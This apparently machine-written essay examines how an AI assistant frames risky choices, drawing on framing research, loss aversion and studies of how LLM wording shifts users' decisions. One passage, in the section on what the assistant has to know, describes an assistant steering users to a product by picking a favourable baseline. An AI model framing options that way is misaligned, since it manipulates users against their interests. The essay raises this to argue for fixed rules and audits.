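# Which default frame should an AI assistant use when it presents risky options?

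## Why an assistant cannot present a risk without a frame

Framing means describing a choice in one way when other descriptions would be equally accurate. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 of every 100 die. Both statements give the same information, yet people often choose differently depending on which one they hear, an effect psychologists and economists have studied since the 1970s. People now bring decisions about savings, medical treatment and job offers to AI assistants. When a user asks for help with two risky options, the assistant has to put the options into words, and its wording can affect which one the user chooses.

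A *frame* is one of several descriptions of the same options that agree on every outcome and probability. The *default frame* is the one an assistant uses when the user has not asked for a specific frame. Classic decision theory holds that the frame should not affect which option people choose. Kühberger (2023) calls this requirement description invariance in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*. A *consistent chooser* meets it by picking the same option whichever frame the assistant uses. Many people do not, though Kühberger interprets their shifts as showing how judgment adapts to circumstances, not simply as irrationality.

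*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses the word more broadly. It defines a "decision frame" as the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and chances involved. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this conception depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's norms, habits and character. An assistant controls only the wording.

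### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration comes from the same 1981 article. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A separate group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In that group, 22% chose the first programme.

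Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, so the wording alone lowered the share choosing it by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal in several groups, including university faculty and physicians. But different people answered the two versions, so the percentages show how much a group's choices change, not how many individuals would contradict themselves.

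Their explanation depends on the *reference point*, the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. The word "saved" leads readers to count from 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" leads them to count from no deaths, so every death is a loss. Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's model of choice under risk, adds that each additional gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. A sure gain of 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as a gain of 600, so people take it. A sure loss of 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as a loss of 600, so they gamble. A description's *baseline* is the reference point it supplies, which may differ from the one the reader would have used unprompted.

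That account leaves out a mismatch in how the options are described. In the classic problem, the description of the gamble includes both its good and its bad side, but the description of the sure option includes only one. The gain version tells the reader what happens to 200 people and leaves the fate of the other 400 to be worked out, while the loss version gives the fate of the 400 and leaves out the 200. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested how much of the effect comes from this mismatch. They described each option in three ways (good side only, bad side only, both sides), which gave nine pairs of options in each frame and 81 possible comparisons between the frames. In two samples, one of 906 online participants and one of 521 students, each person made four choices in one of the 18 combinations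 of frame and option pair.

Pairing options with mismatched descriptions could enlarge, cancel or reverse the framing effect. When both options were described in terms of both gains and losses in both frames, an effect remained, about half the size of the standard one. Earlier and smaller studies had mostly found that it disappeared under these conditions, and only 97 of DeKay and Dou's participants had seen the fully described versions, so the result needed to be checked.

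*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports choices by 1,697 American adults, recruited to resemble the census on most counts, though too few had little formal education. Under the standard wording, participants took the gamble in 23.8% of choices in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame, a gap of about 24 points. With complete descriptions, they took it in 25.0% and 34.9% of choices, a gap of about 10 points. The gap was much larger between the two most extreme wordings. In terms of the 1981 problem, participants gambled 11.3% of the time when they read only "200 people are saved" against "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved", and 82.3% of the time when they read only "400 people die" against "a 1/3 chance that no people die".

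Part of the classic effect may therefore not be framing in the strict sense. A reader can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading the two sentences describe different prospects, and a reader whose choice changes with the wording is not being inconsistent. Complete descriptions rule out this reading, and the few words an assistant would need to add remove more than half of the gap. The rest may come from small choices of phrasing. In the model that best accounted for the remaining effect in DeKay's data, readers treat "some people will not be saved" as milder than "no one will be saved", though DeKay had not registered that version of the model in advance.

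### A simplified value rule and a worked example

Lives saved and lost make a vivid demonstration but an awkward tool for comparing defaults, and money is easier to compute with. The calculations need one more concept. *Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and the ratio of the two weights is written λ. It explains why most people turn down a coin toss that would win or lose them the same sum. The simplified rule for all the worked examples is:

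- a gain of x counts as x;
- a loss of x counts as a loss of λx, with λ = 2;
- a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

The figure of 2 is well supported as an average. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Other estimates vary more widely. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 and a 2018 estimate of 1.31, which Walasek, Mullett and Stewart drew from 17 studies of financial lotteries.

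The rule leaves out two parts of full prospect theory. One is the curvature that makes each further gain or loss matter less, and the other is the weighting of probabilities, by which people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. Without them, the rule yields a tie in both frames of the disease problem, because saving 200 lives for sure and a one-third chance of saving 600 have the same average, and doubling the weight of every loss doesn't break the tie when all the outcomes are losses. Loss aversion alone reverses a choice only when the reference point moves so that some outcomes switch between gains and losses, as in the next example.

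Suppose a user has $20,000 in savings and expects to end the year with $21,000. Option A adds $1,000 for sure. Option B has an equal chance of adding $2,200 or nothing. An assistant could measure the outcomes from the $20,000 the user has or from the $21,000 the user expects.

| Counted from | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1,000 | ½ × 2,200 + ½ × 0 = 1,100 | B |
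| $21,000 | 0 | ½ × 1,200 − ½ × 2 × 1,000 = −400 | A |

Neither option can produce a loss when outcomes are measured from $20,000, and B is better because its average is higher. If they are measured from the expected $21,000 instead, A matches the expectation, while B either exceeds it by $1,200 or falls $1,000 short, and the shortfall counts double. The user's bank balance, the options and the odds are the same in both rows.

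The reversal occurs for any λ above 1.2, because B in the second row is worth 600 − 500λ, which is then below zero. Even the low estimate of 1.31 is enough. A user whose λ is below 1.2 takes B both times and so chooses consistently for this pair. The result in the first row is more fragile, since B leads by only 100 and modest curvature would reverse that. If a gain of x counted as x raised to some power below about 0.88, A would win from $20,000 too. The example therefore shows how a frame can affect a person whom the rule describes, and many people will not fit the rule.

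When a user chooses differently under two frames, the natural way to decide which choice they really want is to look to their *reflective preferences*, those they would stand by after seeing the options in several frames and thinking them over. Tversky and Kahneman compared a change of frame to walking through a mountain range and seeing one peak rise above another, then sink below it. A hiker can tell that some of these impressions of height must be wrong without knowing which. A survey could settle the question for mountains, but there is no such measurement for preferences. Tversky and Kahneman thought people would wish their choices not to depend on the frame, but often cannot say how to resolve a conflict once they notice it, as in the disease problem. Researchers can let people reconsider conflicting choices and see which ones they keep. Economists disagree over whether loss aversion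 is a mistake to correct or part of what a person wants. An assistant has to write its answer before anyone has established which choice this user would keep or whether their loss aversion is a mistake.

### Assistants already frame

This matters because assistants often change the tone of the information they pass on. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. Across the four models, the rate ranged from 14.5% to 34.5% for the reviews and from 21.9% to 26.2% for the interviews. Changes from positive to negative were rare, at most 1.8%. Far more often, a summary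 made a review less positive, or made an interview more negative or more neutral.

"Framing" in that study means tone, which is looser than a gain or loss baseline. A summary can also change its tone by dropping facts, which would not count as a change of frame under the definition above. The models were small or old even then, and Alessa and colleagues did not test whether readers decided differently. Still, they found as a side result that explicitly telling a model to be an unbiased summariser and to avoid framing bias had almost no effect. Its rate of changed labels went from 14.5% to 15.2% on the reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on the interviews.

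*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about actual decisions. It defines rhetorical misalignment as a model presenting information in a way that leads people to worse decisions than the same information would allow. The researchers recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and collected 939 answers to questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Participants answered a question on their own, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then revise their answer. The researchers counted a change from right to wrong as harmful and a change from wrong to right as helpful.

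| Model | Harmful changes | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.7% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 3 8B, SFT version | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 3 8B, DPO version | 3.2% | 10.1% |

Averaged over the models, harmful changes made up 2.81% of all answers and helpful changes about 17.3%, or about six helpful changes for each harmful one. Whatever effect the wording had, reading the analysis helped people overall, raising their accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%.

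It is harder to say how much of the harm came from wording. Among participants who had started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model's own answer was wrong, so bad content explains some of the harm. But 5.6% abandoned a right answer even when the model's answer was also right. Some people change their minds whenever they reconsider a question, and the study's design provides no way to separate them from people who were swayed by the wording.

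The link to loss aversion is even weaker, because it rests on participants' written reasons. Cheng and colleagues sorted those reasons by the bias they seemed to reflect. Deference to the AI as an expert was the most common, at 58.9% of coded cases, while loss aversion was one of the other patterns they noticed. In their example, a participant had correctly judged that a patient who heard well had no problem that needed attention, but switched after the analysis mentioned that earwax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". That phrase does seem to make a potential loss vivid, but the example is one person's explanation of an error, written after the correct answer had appeared on the screen.

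To separate the effect of wording from that of content, the researchers held the facts fixed and varied the language. In this part of the study, they simulated the doctors reading the text by prompting one language model in two ways, to reason by the rules of probability and to show common human biases. The two versions disagreed on 1.1% of cases when GPT-5.1 phrased the facts and on 16.0% when the worst of the small models did. Better models may therefore do less harm through wording, at least to simulated doctors.

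Users also introduce frames when they word their questions. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the advice seven models gave on 240 high-stakes scenarios in health, finance, careers and consumer law. The researchers stated the same probability as either the chance of success (gain wording) or the chance of failure (loss wording). The advice, which could be yes, no or uncertain, changed category in 32.4% of matched cases, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common shift was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Human raters who did not know which wording had produced which answer judged that the answers to loss-worded questions presented more risk, 3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale. A worried user who asks about the chance of failure may well get a more cautious answer.

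Framing also affects models when they have to choose for themselves. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that six older models picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording when they had nothing else to read. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), models that reason at length before answering stay closer to the highest average payoff and react less to presentation than conversational models do. However, even a model that would choose B under any description still has to describe B to someone whose choice may depend on the wording.

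### Leaving out the baseline does not help

Even if the assistant leaves out the baseline, most readers will still judge the outcomes by comparison with something. The assistant could write that Option A ends in $21,000 and Option B in $22,200 or $20,000 with even odds, without mentioning gain or loss. That wording would favour neither row of the savings table, but the reader would still have to judge whether $20,000 is acceptable or disappointing.

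In *Searching for the reference point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) estimated people's reference points from choices with stakes of up to a week's salary. The two most common in their experiment were the status quo and the security level, which is the highest of the options' worst outcomes. They found little support for reference points based on expectations. In the savings example, the status quo is $20,000. The worst outcome is $21,000 under A and $20,000 under B, so the security level is $21,000. These are the two reference points that gave opposite answers. Two users with the same savings and the same λ could therefore read the same sentence, with no baseline stated, and choose differently because each supplied a different baseline.

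People differ in the reference points they use. *Reference Point Formation*, by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, compared three and found that the status quo was the most common, followed by the earnings the experimenter had said to expect, then the average that peers expected to earn. An assistant could likewise set a user's reference point by giving a forecast earlier in the conversation. Outside the laboratory, as Tversky and Kahneman noted, the reference point is usually a state to which a person has adapted, but sometimes a social norm or an aspiration. In their example, a racegoer who has lost $140 is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. Relative to the racegoer's current position, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. But the racegoer may, without any prompting, count from the start of the day and see the bet as a chance to break even or end $150 down, which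 makes taking it more likely.

Grammar is also an obstacle, because a statement of probability has to name an outcome. Zhang and colleagues included a neutral version of each scenario, without gain or loss vocabulary, but it still gave the chance of the favourable outcome, so they treated comparisons with it as secondary. Their most effective remedy was to convert probabilities into one standard form, which cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7% in a test on three models. Using the same form every time made the advice much more consistent, but someone still has to choose that form.

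So an assistant that leaves out the baseline still has a default, which is to let each reader's habits determine the frame. That may be the right policy, but it needs defending on its merits. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a frame sometimes also changes how the outcome of a choice feels. For example, someone who thinks in terms of total wealth may take an occasional loss less hard than someone who counts each one. They wrote that in such cases "the adoption of a decision frame is an ethically significant act."

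Six defaults have a serious case behind them:

- The assistant could count from where the person stands today, so that A is a gain of $1,000 and B an even chance of $2,200 or nothing.
- It could give a *final-state description*, which says where each outcome would leave the person in total, with no mention of gain or loss.
- It could count from what the person had been expecting, so that ending the year with $20,000 appears as a shortfall of $1,000.
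- It could encourage *broad bracketing*, judging the risk together with the person's other risks, in place of *narrow bracketing*, which means judging it alone.
- It could let the user pick the reference point, and ask when the user has not named one.
- It could set several frames side by side and leave the comparison to the user.

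## Counting from where the person stands today

An assistant with this default measures every outcome against what the person has now, so the savings example becomes a choice between a sure gain of $1,000 (Option A) and an even chance of $2,200 or nothing (Option B). Many people would put it that way themselves. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people rarely consider small sums as part of their total wealth. Offered a $20 bet on a coin toss, people think of winning, losing or staying as they are, rather than of a choice between their present wealth and an even chance of having $20 more or less. Prospect theory usually uses the status quo as its reference point.

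Using the person's current position as the default also has practical advantages. A user can check today's balance against a bank statement, and gains and losses counted from it are the sums the user will receive or pay. The assistant doesn't have to guess what the user hopes for or expects. It can also do little to shift this baseline, whereas one optimistic forecast could change a user's expectations.

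What people have today is also often what they feel is theirs to keep. *Where There's Hope, There's Life* (Clarke and Oakley, 2024) gives the example of a homeowner who will take more risks to save a house from repossession than to acquire a second one.

The evidence on how many people measure gains and losses from the status quo is mixed. Of the 139 people in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues, about 30% did so, and about as many measured from the security level, the most they could be sure of getting. But the two reference points are the same when one option is to keep exactly what one has and the other could leave one worse off. Baillon and colleagues expect that a large majority would then measure from that shared point. The status quo is therefore best supported as a default for choices of that kind.

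### Three meanings of the status quo

When a person would lose something by doing nothing, "the status quo" becomes ambiguous. *Reference Point Effects*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, lists what a person currently has and what the person gets by doing nothing as separate candidates for the reference point. If a sure option is offered, it is another candidate.

Suppose the user's account will charge $500 in fees over the year unless the user picks A or B. The user has $20,000 today, would have $19,500 after doing nothing, and can have $21,000 for sure by choosing A. Under the simplified rule, in which losses count double, the options compare as follows:

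| Counted from | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (today's balance) | 1,000 | 1,100 | B |
| $19,500 (doing nothing) | 1,500 | 1,600 | B |
| $21,000 (the sure option) | 0 | −400 | A |

Counting from the do-nothing figure instead of today's balance adds $500 to every gain and leaves B ahead. Counting from the sure option puts A ahead, as counting from the expected $21,000 did.

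Counting from today's balance and counting from the do-nothing figure can also favor different choices. Suppose A and B are no longer available, and the only way to avoid the fees is an investment with an even chance of leaving the user with $20,200 or $19,000. If the assistant counts from today's $20,000, doing nothing is a certain loss of $500, which counts as −1,000. The investment either gains $200 or loses $1,000, which averages −900, so investing is better. If the assistant counts from the do-nothing figure of $19,500, doing nothing is worth 0, while the investment either gains $700 or loses $500, which averages −150, so doing nothing is better. This reversal occurs for any λ above 1.4, so an assistant told only to "count from the status quo" could lead this user to either choice.

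### When people count from the sure option

Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, argue that people choosing between a sure thing and a gamble count gains and losses from the sure thing, because that is what they get if they refuse the gamble. There is some support for this in medicine. Baillon and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which van Osch and co-workers asked people to think aloud while choosing between a guaranteed number of years of life and a gamble. People most often reasoned about how many years they could gain or lose relative to the guaranteed number.

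Mellers and Yin also reject the assumption that people feel neutral about their reference point. In their account, people who feel good about the sure option tend to be loss averse around it, while people who feel bad about it tend to be gain seeking, which means a gain affects them more than an equal loss. People's choices also depend on how much weight they give the gamble's worse outcome.

In three studies, participants made one choice and rated how they would feel about each option and outcome, from −5 to 5. In one study, 776 people chose between a certain job and a risky one. For example, the certain job was in a place with an average winter temperature of 40°F, and the risky job had equal chances of 20°F and 60°F. Of those who felt good about the certain job, 84% had loss-averse ratings and 80% chose it. Of those who felt bad about it, 13% had loss-averse ratings and 56% chose it.

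In another study, 1,200 people considered a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning or losing the same sum, between $5 and $500. About four in ten felt good about refusing, even though refusing would leave them where they were, which prospect theory treats as neutral. Of that group, 80% turned the bet down, compared with 36% of those who felt bad about refusing.

The remaining study used the disease problem with 630 participants. 70% of those who read the gain version felt good about saving 200 lives, and 79% of those who read the loss version felt bad about 400 deaths. Some of the strongest feelings were about the supposedly neutral points, with average ratings of −4.52 for no lives saved and 4.62 for no lives lost.

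Across the three studies, the theory matched the choices of 78% to 85% of participants, against 59% to 74% for prospect theory. But the comparison was uneven, because Mellers and Yin predicted each person's choice from that person's own ratings of the two options, while prospect theory gave one prediction for everyone who saw the same kind of problem. In the job and betting studies, people rated the options after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. The rating scale also matters, because someone who gives the sure option a 4 can rate the better outcome only one point higher but the worse outcome up to nine points lower, and so will probably look loss averse.

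These problems weaken the comparison between theories more than they weaken the finding that feelings about the sure option vary. In the savings example, some users will compare B's bad outcome with Option A's certain $21,000 and see a $1,000 loss, even if the assistant has described that outcome as no change from today.

### The status quo label has its own appeal

How the status quo is described can also affect a choice when the numbers stay the same. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, offered students an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agoras, about $2.70. When asked whether they wanted to play, 32% said yes. When the same students chose between the gamble and "0 with certainty", 49% gambled.

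Both versions have a baseline of zero, a possible gain of 1,000 and a possible loss of 1,000. Loss aversion counted from zero predicts the same choice in each, so it cannot explain the gap of 17 percentage points. Ert and Erev suggest that people have learned from tricky offers, such as spam emails, to be wary when someone invites them to give up their current position. They also list other researchers' explanations, including a preference for inaction and the impression that someone is recommending the status quo. That impression seems especially likely when an adviser describes the options.

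The effect disappeared when the researchers stated the same sum as 10 shekels, with 53% and 52% taking the gamble. Some caution about losses also remains without the label. In a separate study with larger stakes, only 22% of students accepted an even chance of winning or losing 100 shekels, even though the alternative was just "0 for sure".

Still, the result is evidence against calling this baseline neutral. An assistant that asks "Do you want to move your savings or leave them where they are?" may make staying more attractive than one that lists two accounts with the same figures. If the user stays, the assistant could mistake a response to its own wording for a strong dislike of losses. A defender of the default can keep today's balance as the zero point but stop labelling the current account, and list "do nothing" as one option among several. That should help, although most users will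 recognise the account they already have.

### A windfall or loss that has not sunk in

People do not always adjust as soon as their circumstances change. Suppose the user had $21,000 last week, has since lost $1,000, and still thinks of $21,000 as normal. The simplified rule again favours B if outcomes are counted from today's balance, but if they are counted from last week's, it favours A, which is certain to restore the lost $1,000. When no sure option would restore the money, a loss the user hasn't adjusted to can instead make a gamble more tempting, as it does for the racegoer who wants to break even.

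Windfalls raise the same difficulty in reverse, because a person may feel that money is theirs before it arrives. Clarke and Oakley describe an heir who already regards a promised house as theirs and will therefore take more risks to defend it against a legal challenge than someone who sees it as a windfall that may not come.

A defender of this frame can reply that this lag is a reason to use today's position. The user no longer has last week's $21,000, and stating the current balance clearly may help them adjust. For an inheritance, the assistant can count only what the heir already owns and mention the rest separately. This reply works well for someone who hasn't caught up with events. It is weaker if the user needs $21,000 for a tuition bill, because the old balance is then a target, and counting from today's balance leaves it out.

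### A patient whose health is declining

For some patients, no option preserves the health they have today. A patient who can now walk ten blocks might manage only four in a year without treatment, or seven with it. With treatment, the patient loses three blocks compared with today but gains three compared with doing nothing. An assistant that mentioned only the loss would make a useful treatment look harmful.

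The obvious fix is to measure the outcome of doing nothing from today as well, so that the patient compares losing three blocks with losing six. This makes the comparison fair, but it presents both options as losses, which tends to encourage gambling, as in the disease problem. Rasiel, Weinfurt and Schulman (2005), in *Can Prospect Theory Explain Risk-Seeking Behavior by Terminally Ill Patients?*, use this tendency to explain why some patients with life-threatening conditions choose risky treatments as they get worse. They add that a patient's reference point may take time to adjust after a change in diagnosis. The patient may therefore still be counting from earlier, better health when the assistant counts from today.

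Drawing attention to the decline in health that comes with age can also make a procedure seem less unpleasant. Schwartz, Goldberg and Hazen (2008), in *Prospect theory, reference points, and health decisions*, consider an invasive screening test such as a colonoscopy. Their argument depends on the curvature that the simplified rule leaves out, which makes each further loss count for less. A patient who first thinks about the decline adds the burden of the test to a larger loss, so the test seems less unpleasant than it would to a patient thinking only of today's health. If the pain of a loss equalled the square root of its size, for example, a burden of 1 would count as 1 by itself but only about 0.27 on top of a decline of 3, since √4 − √3 ≈ 0.27.

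Schwartz and colleagues proposed using this shift to encourage screening. They illustrated it with remarks from focus groups about prostate cancer, but left open how well it would work. If it does work, an assistant could make the same test seem better or worse by mentioning or omitting the effects of ageing, even if it counted from today's health both times. The best reply from a defender of this frame is to require the assistant to state the expected decline whenever it affects the choice, whether or not that makes the test more attractive.

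Counting from where the person stands today requires facts about doing nothing, and these are often missing even from patient decision aids, which set out the options for a medical choice. *What happens if I do nothing?* (Hoffmann, Beckhaus and Del Mar, 2021) examined 471 of these aids. Of these, 270 included an option of no active intervention, but only 99 gave numbers for its consequences. The reviewers judged that another 77 could reasonably have done so, which means numbers were missing from 44% of the 176 aids that could have included them.

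### A present position that is unjust or accidental

What a person has today may be the result of unfair treatment or a mistake. If an employer has underpaid someone for years, counting from the current salary makes fair pay look like a gain and continued underpayment look like no change. If a bank has credited $1,000 to the wrong account, counting from that account's current balance makes returning the money look like a loss.

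A defender can answer that using someone's current position as a baseline doesn't mean approving of it. To count from a fair salary, the assistant would have to decide what the user deserves, often after hearing only one side of a dispute. It can instead count from the actual salary and mention that colleagues in the same job earn more. This answer is reasonable as a point about measurement, but Ert and Erev's result suggests that presenting something as the status quo can make it more appealing. The argument from entitlement also fails for the underpaid worker, who feels entitled to more than the present salary.

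### What the assistant has to know

To use this default well, an assistant needs to know the person's current position and when that information was accurate. It also has to decide what to include (the savings account alone, or debts and other assets too) and know what will happen if the person does nothing, and by when. Account fees are easy to look up, but the course of an illness has to be estimated, so the assistant still has to do some forecasting even though it doesn't have to guess what the person hopes for.

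An assistant could favour one product by choosing whichever of the three baselines makes it look better, without stating any false numbers. It could sell Option B over Option A by counting from today's balance, or sell A by counting from the sure $21,000 and describing B as risking a $1,000 loss. An assistant run by the bank that charges the fees could count from $19,500, which would leave the $500 charge out of the comparison and make the investment that would avoid it appear to put $500 at risk.

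A fixed rule would make it harder for the assistant to change its baseline from one product to another. The assistant could always measure every option from today's balance and show the result of doing nothing on a separate line. Users could then check the arithmetic, and an auditor could look for conversations in which the baseline changed with the product.

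## Describing where each option leaves the person

Which choice looks best can depend on whether outcomes are measured from today's balance, from the result of doing nothing or from the sure option. An assistant that describes only final states doesn't have to pick one of these baselines. It would tell the user who faces $500 in fees that doing nothing leaves $19,500 and that the investment leaves $20,200 or $19,000 with even odds. It would tell the patient whose walking is getting worse that in a year they might manage seven blocks with treatment and four without. It wouldn't have to call seven blocks a gain of three over no treatment or a loss of three from today. Describing final states also prevents a seller from making one product look better than another by switching baselines.

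### Why end results might be all that matters

The theoretical case for final-state descriptions comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their average utility, weighted by probability. Economists often take the outcomes to be totals, meaning what the person will own once the uncertainty is over. On that reading, two options that lead to the same totals with the same probabilities are equally good. The words "gain" and "loss" should not affect the choice, and a final-state description omits them.

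Kahneman and Tversky, in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, could think of only two ways to guarantee that people choose the same option under every description. One is to go by the average outcome alone, which they thought clearly inadequate for financial choices. The other is to convert every version of a problem into the same standard form before choosing. The statistician Robert Schlaifer had already given business students this advice in 1959, when he told them to think in terms of total assets rather than gains and losses.

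Kahneman and Tversky called the advice to think in terms of total assets "easier to give than to follow", partly because the sums quickly become too hard to do by intuition. An assistant can do those sums for the user. But they also said that people find it more natural to think about money as gains and losses, except when they might be ruined, and an assistant doesn't remove that difficulty.

### A bonus that changes the choice

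The best evidence that people overlook end results comes from two problems in Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). The sums were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 a month. One group of 70 people imagined receiving 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and another group of 68 imagined receiving 2,000. Each group then chose between a sure option and a gamble.

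| Bonus received first | Sure option | Gamble (even odds) | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | gain 500 | gain 1,000 or nothing | 84% |
| 2,000 | lose 500 | lose 1,000 or nothing | 31% |

With the bonus included, the two problems are the same. The sure option leaves a person 1,500 better off than before the bonus, and the gamble leaves them 2,000 or 1,000 better off. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people had ignored the bonus because both options included it, a tendency they called the isolation effect.

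If an assistant described only the end results, the two problems would be worded identically, so the wording could not produce the gap of 53 percentage points. This matters in practice because companies pay people before asking them to choose. For example, an investment platform could credit new customers with $2,000 and present its products as ways to avoid losing the money, or credit them with $1,000 and present the same end results as chances to add to it.

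The experiment doesn't show which answer people would give to the merged version, or which answer is right. "1,500 better off than before" also isn't a final state, because it is a gain measured from the money people had before the bonus. To give a final total, the researchers would have needed to know what each person owned.

### The savings example in totals

The assistant does know one total in the savings example, the user's $20,000. Option A would raise it to $21,000, and Option B would either raise it to $22,200 or leave it at $20,000, with even odds. To rank the options, the user needs some rule for how much each total is worth. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that an extra sum of money matters less the more a person already has. A common way to express this is logarithmic utility, under which a 10% rise is worth the same whether a person starts with $2,000 or $2 million.

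Under logarithmic utility, an even chance of two totals is worth as much as a sure total equal to the square root of their product. For B, that is √(20,000 × 22,200), or about $21,071, which narrowly beats A's $21,000. B's average is $21,100, so the risk lowers its value by only about $29.

This calculation doesn't use the user's expectations, so the answer is the same whether they had been expecting $20,000 or $21,000. In the fees example, counting from today's balance favoured investing, while counting from the do-nothing figure favoured doing nothing. This method favours investing, because the investment is worth √(20,200 × 19,000), or about $19,591, which is more than the $19,500 left after doing nothing.

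B's lead is small enough that a more cautious user could reasonably choose A. Economists measure this caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. A is the better option when the coefficient is above about 3.5. Two people can therefore read the same totals and choose differently because they value money differently, even if they measure gains and losses from the same starting point.

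*Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (Rubinstein, 2006) uses a version of an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin to show a surprising consequence of judging small risks by totals. Suppose a risk-averse person judges every bet by the total wealth it would leave, and would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at any level of wealth up to $4,000. Expected utility theory then implies that this person, with $3,000, would also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $64,000. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second.

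A supporter of final-state descriptions can conclude that refusing the small bet is usually a mistake, and that totals would help people notice it. Rubinstein instead points out that the theory's axioms don't require outcomes to be totals, and that if outcomes can be changes in wealth, the absurd conclusion no longer follows. The appeal to expected utility theory therefore needs a further premise, that how a person arrived at a total makes no difference. This is plausible for money in an account, since $21,000 buys the same things whether its owner had $20,000 or $22,000 the week before. But it is a claim about what people should care about, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

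### How much of their wealth people take into account

People seem to ignore nearly all of their wealth when they choose between gambles. In *Narrow Framing in Risk Aversion Experiments*, Gu, Walker and Yoo (2025) combined three experiments on a Dutch panel with the participants' own reports of their assets and debts. They estimated how much of each person's wealth has to be added to the prizes to explain that person's choices. If people judged gambles by the total wealth they would end up with, all of it would have to be added. The estimate was less than €1 of every €1,000, and less than 10 cents in the largest experiment. An earlier study of 442 Danish adults, which used official wealth records, also found that people judged the prizes almost in isolation from their wealth.

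Larger sums made no systematic difference, even though one group considered hypothetical prizes of €750 to €9,750, a range that includes the stakes in the savings example. Managing the household's finances made no difference either. People took slightly more account of income, but the highest estimate was only €7 for every €1,000 of monthly income.

This could make a large difference to the user with $20,000 in savings. Suppose the user has logarithmic utility but counts only $20 of the savings. B is then worth the same as a sure gain of √(20 × 2,220) − 20, or about $191, so A's sure $1,000 is far better. If the user counts all the savings, B is worth the same as a sure gain of $1,071, which makes it better than A. The two options tie when the user counts a quarter of the savings. A description that reminded the user of the full $20,000 could therefore change the choice from A to B without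 changing how the user values money.

Whether showing totals would be an improvement depends on why people leave their wealth out. Totals supply a relevant fact if people forget about their wealth, but are a distraction if people care about the changes themselves. Gu and colleagues' results fit both explanations. The experiments also described the outcomes as prizes rather than totals, so they provide no evidence on what people would choose if they saw totals.

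### More than one final state

An assistant that wants to describe end results still has to decide which ones. In the savings example, it could give the balance of one account, or subtract the user's debts, or add the value of a house. Under logarithmic utility, A is better when the starting total is below $5,000 and B is better when it is above:

| Starting total | A leaves | B is worth a sure | Better option |
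|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 (savings minus a $17,000 loan) | $4,000 | $3,950 | A |
| $20,000 (savings alone) | $21,000 | $21,071 | B |
| $220,000 (savings plus $200,000 in a house) | $221,000 | $221,097 | B |

The user may not know the right figure either. Gu and colleagues note that people find it hard to work out their exact financial position, and that their choices may depend as much on what they believe they own as on what they do own. About 7% of the participants in each experiment reported owing more than they owned. Logarithmic utility is undefined for negative wealth, so Gu and colleagues had to count these people's wealth as zero.

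An assistant can address this difficulty by asking about large debts and saying what its total includes. An approximate figure is often enough. Any starting total above $5,000 gives the same answer in the table, so the assistant doesn't need to value the house, but it does need to find out about the loan.

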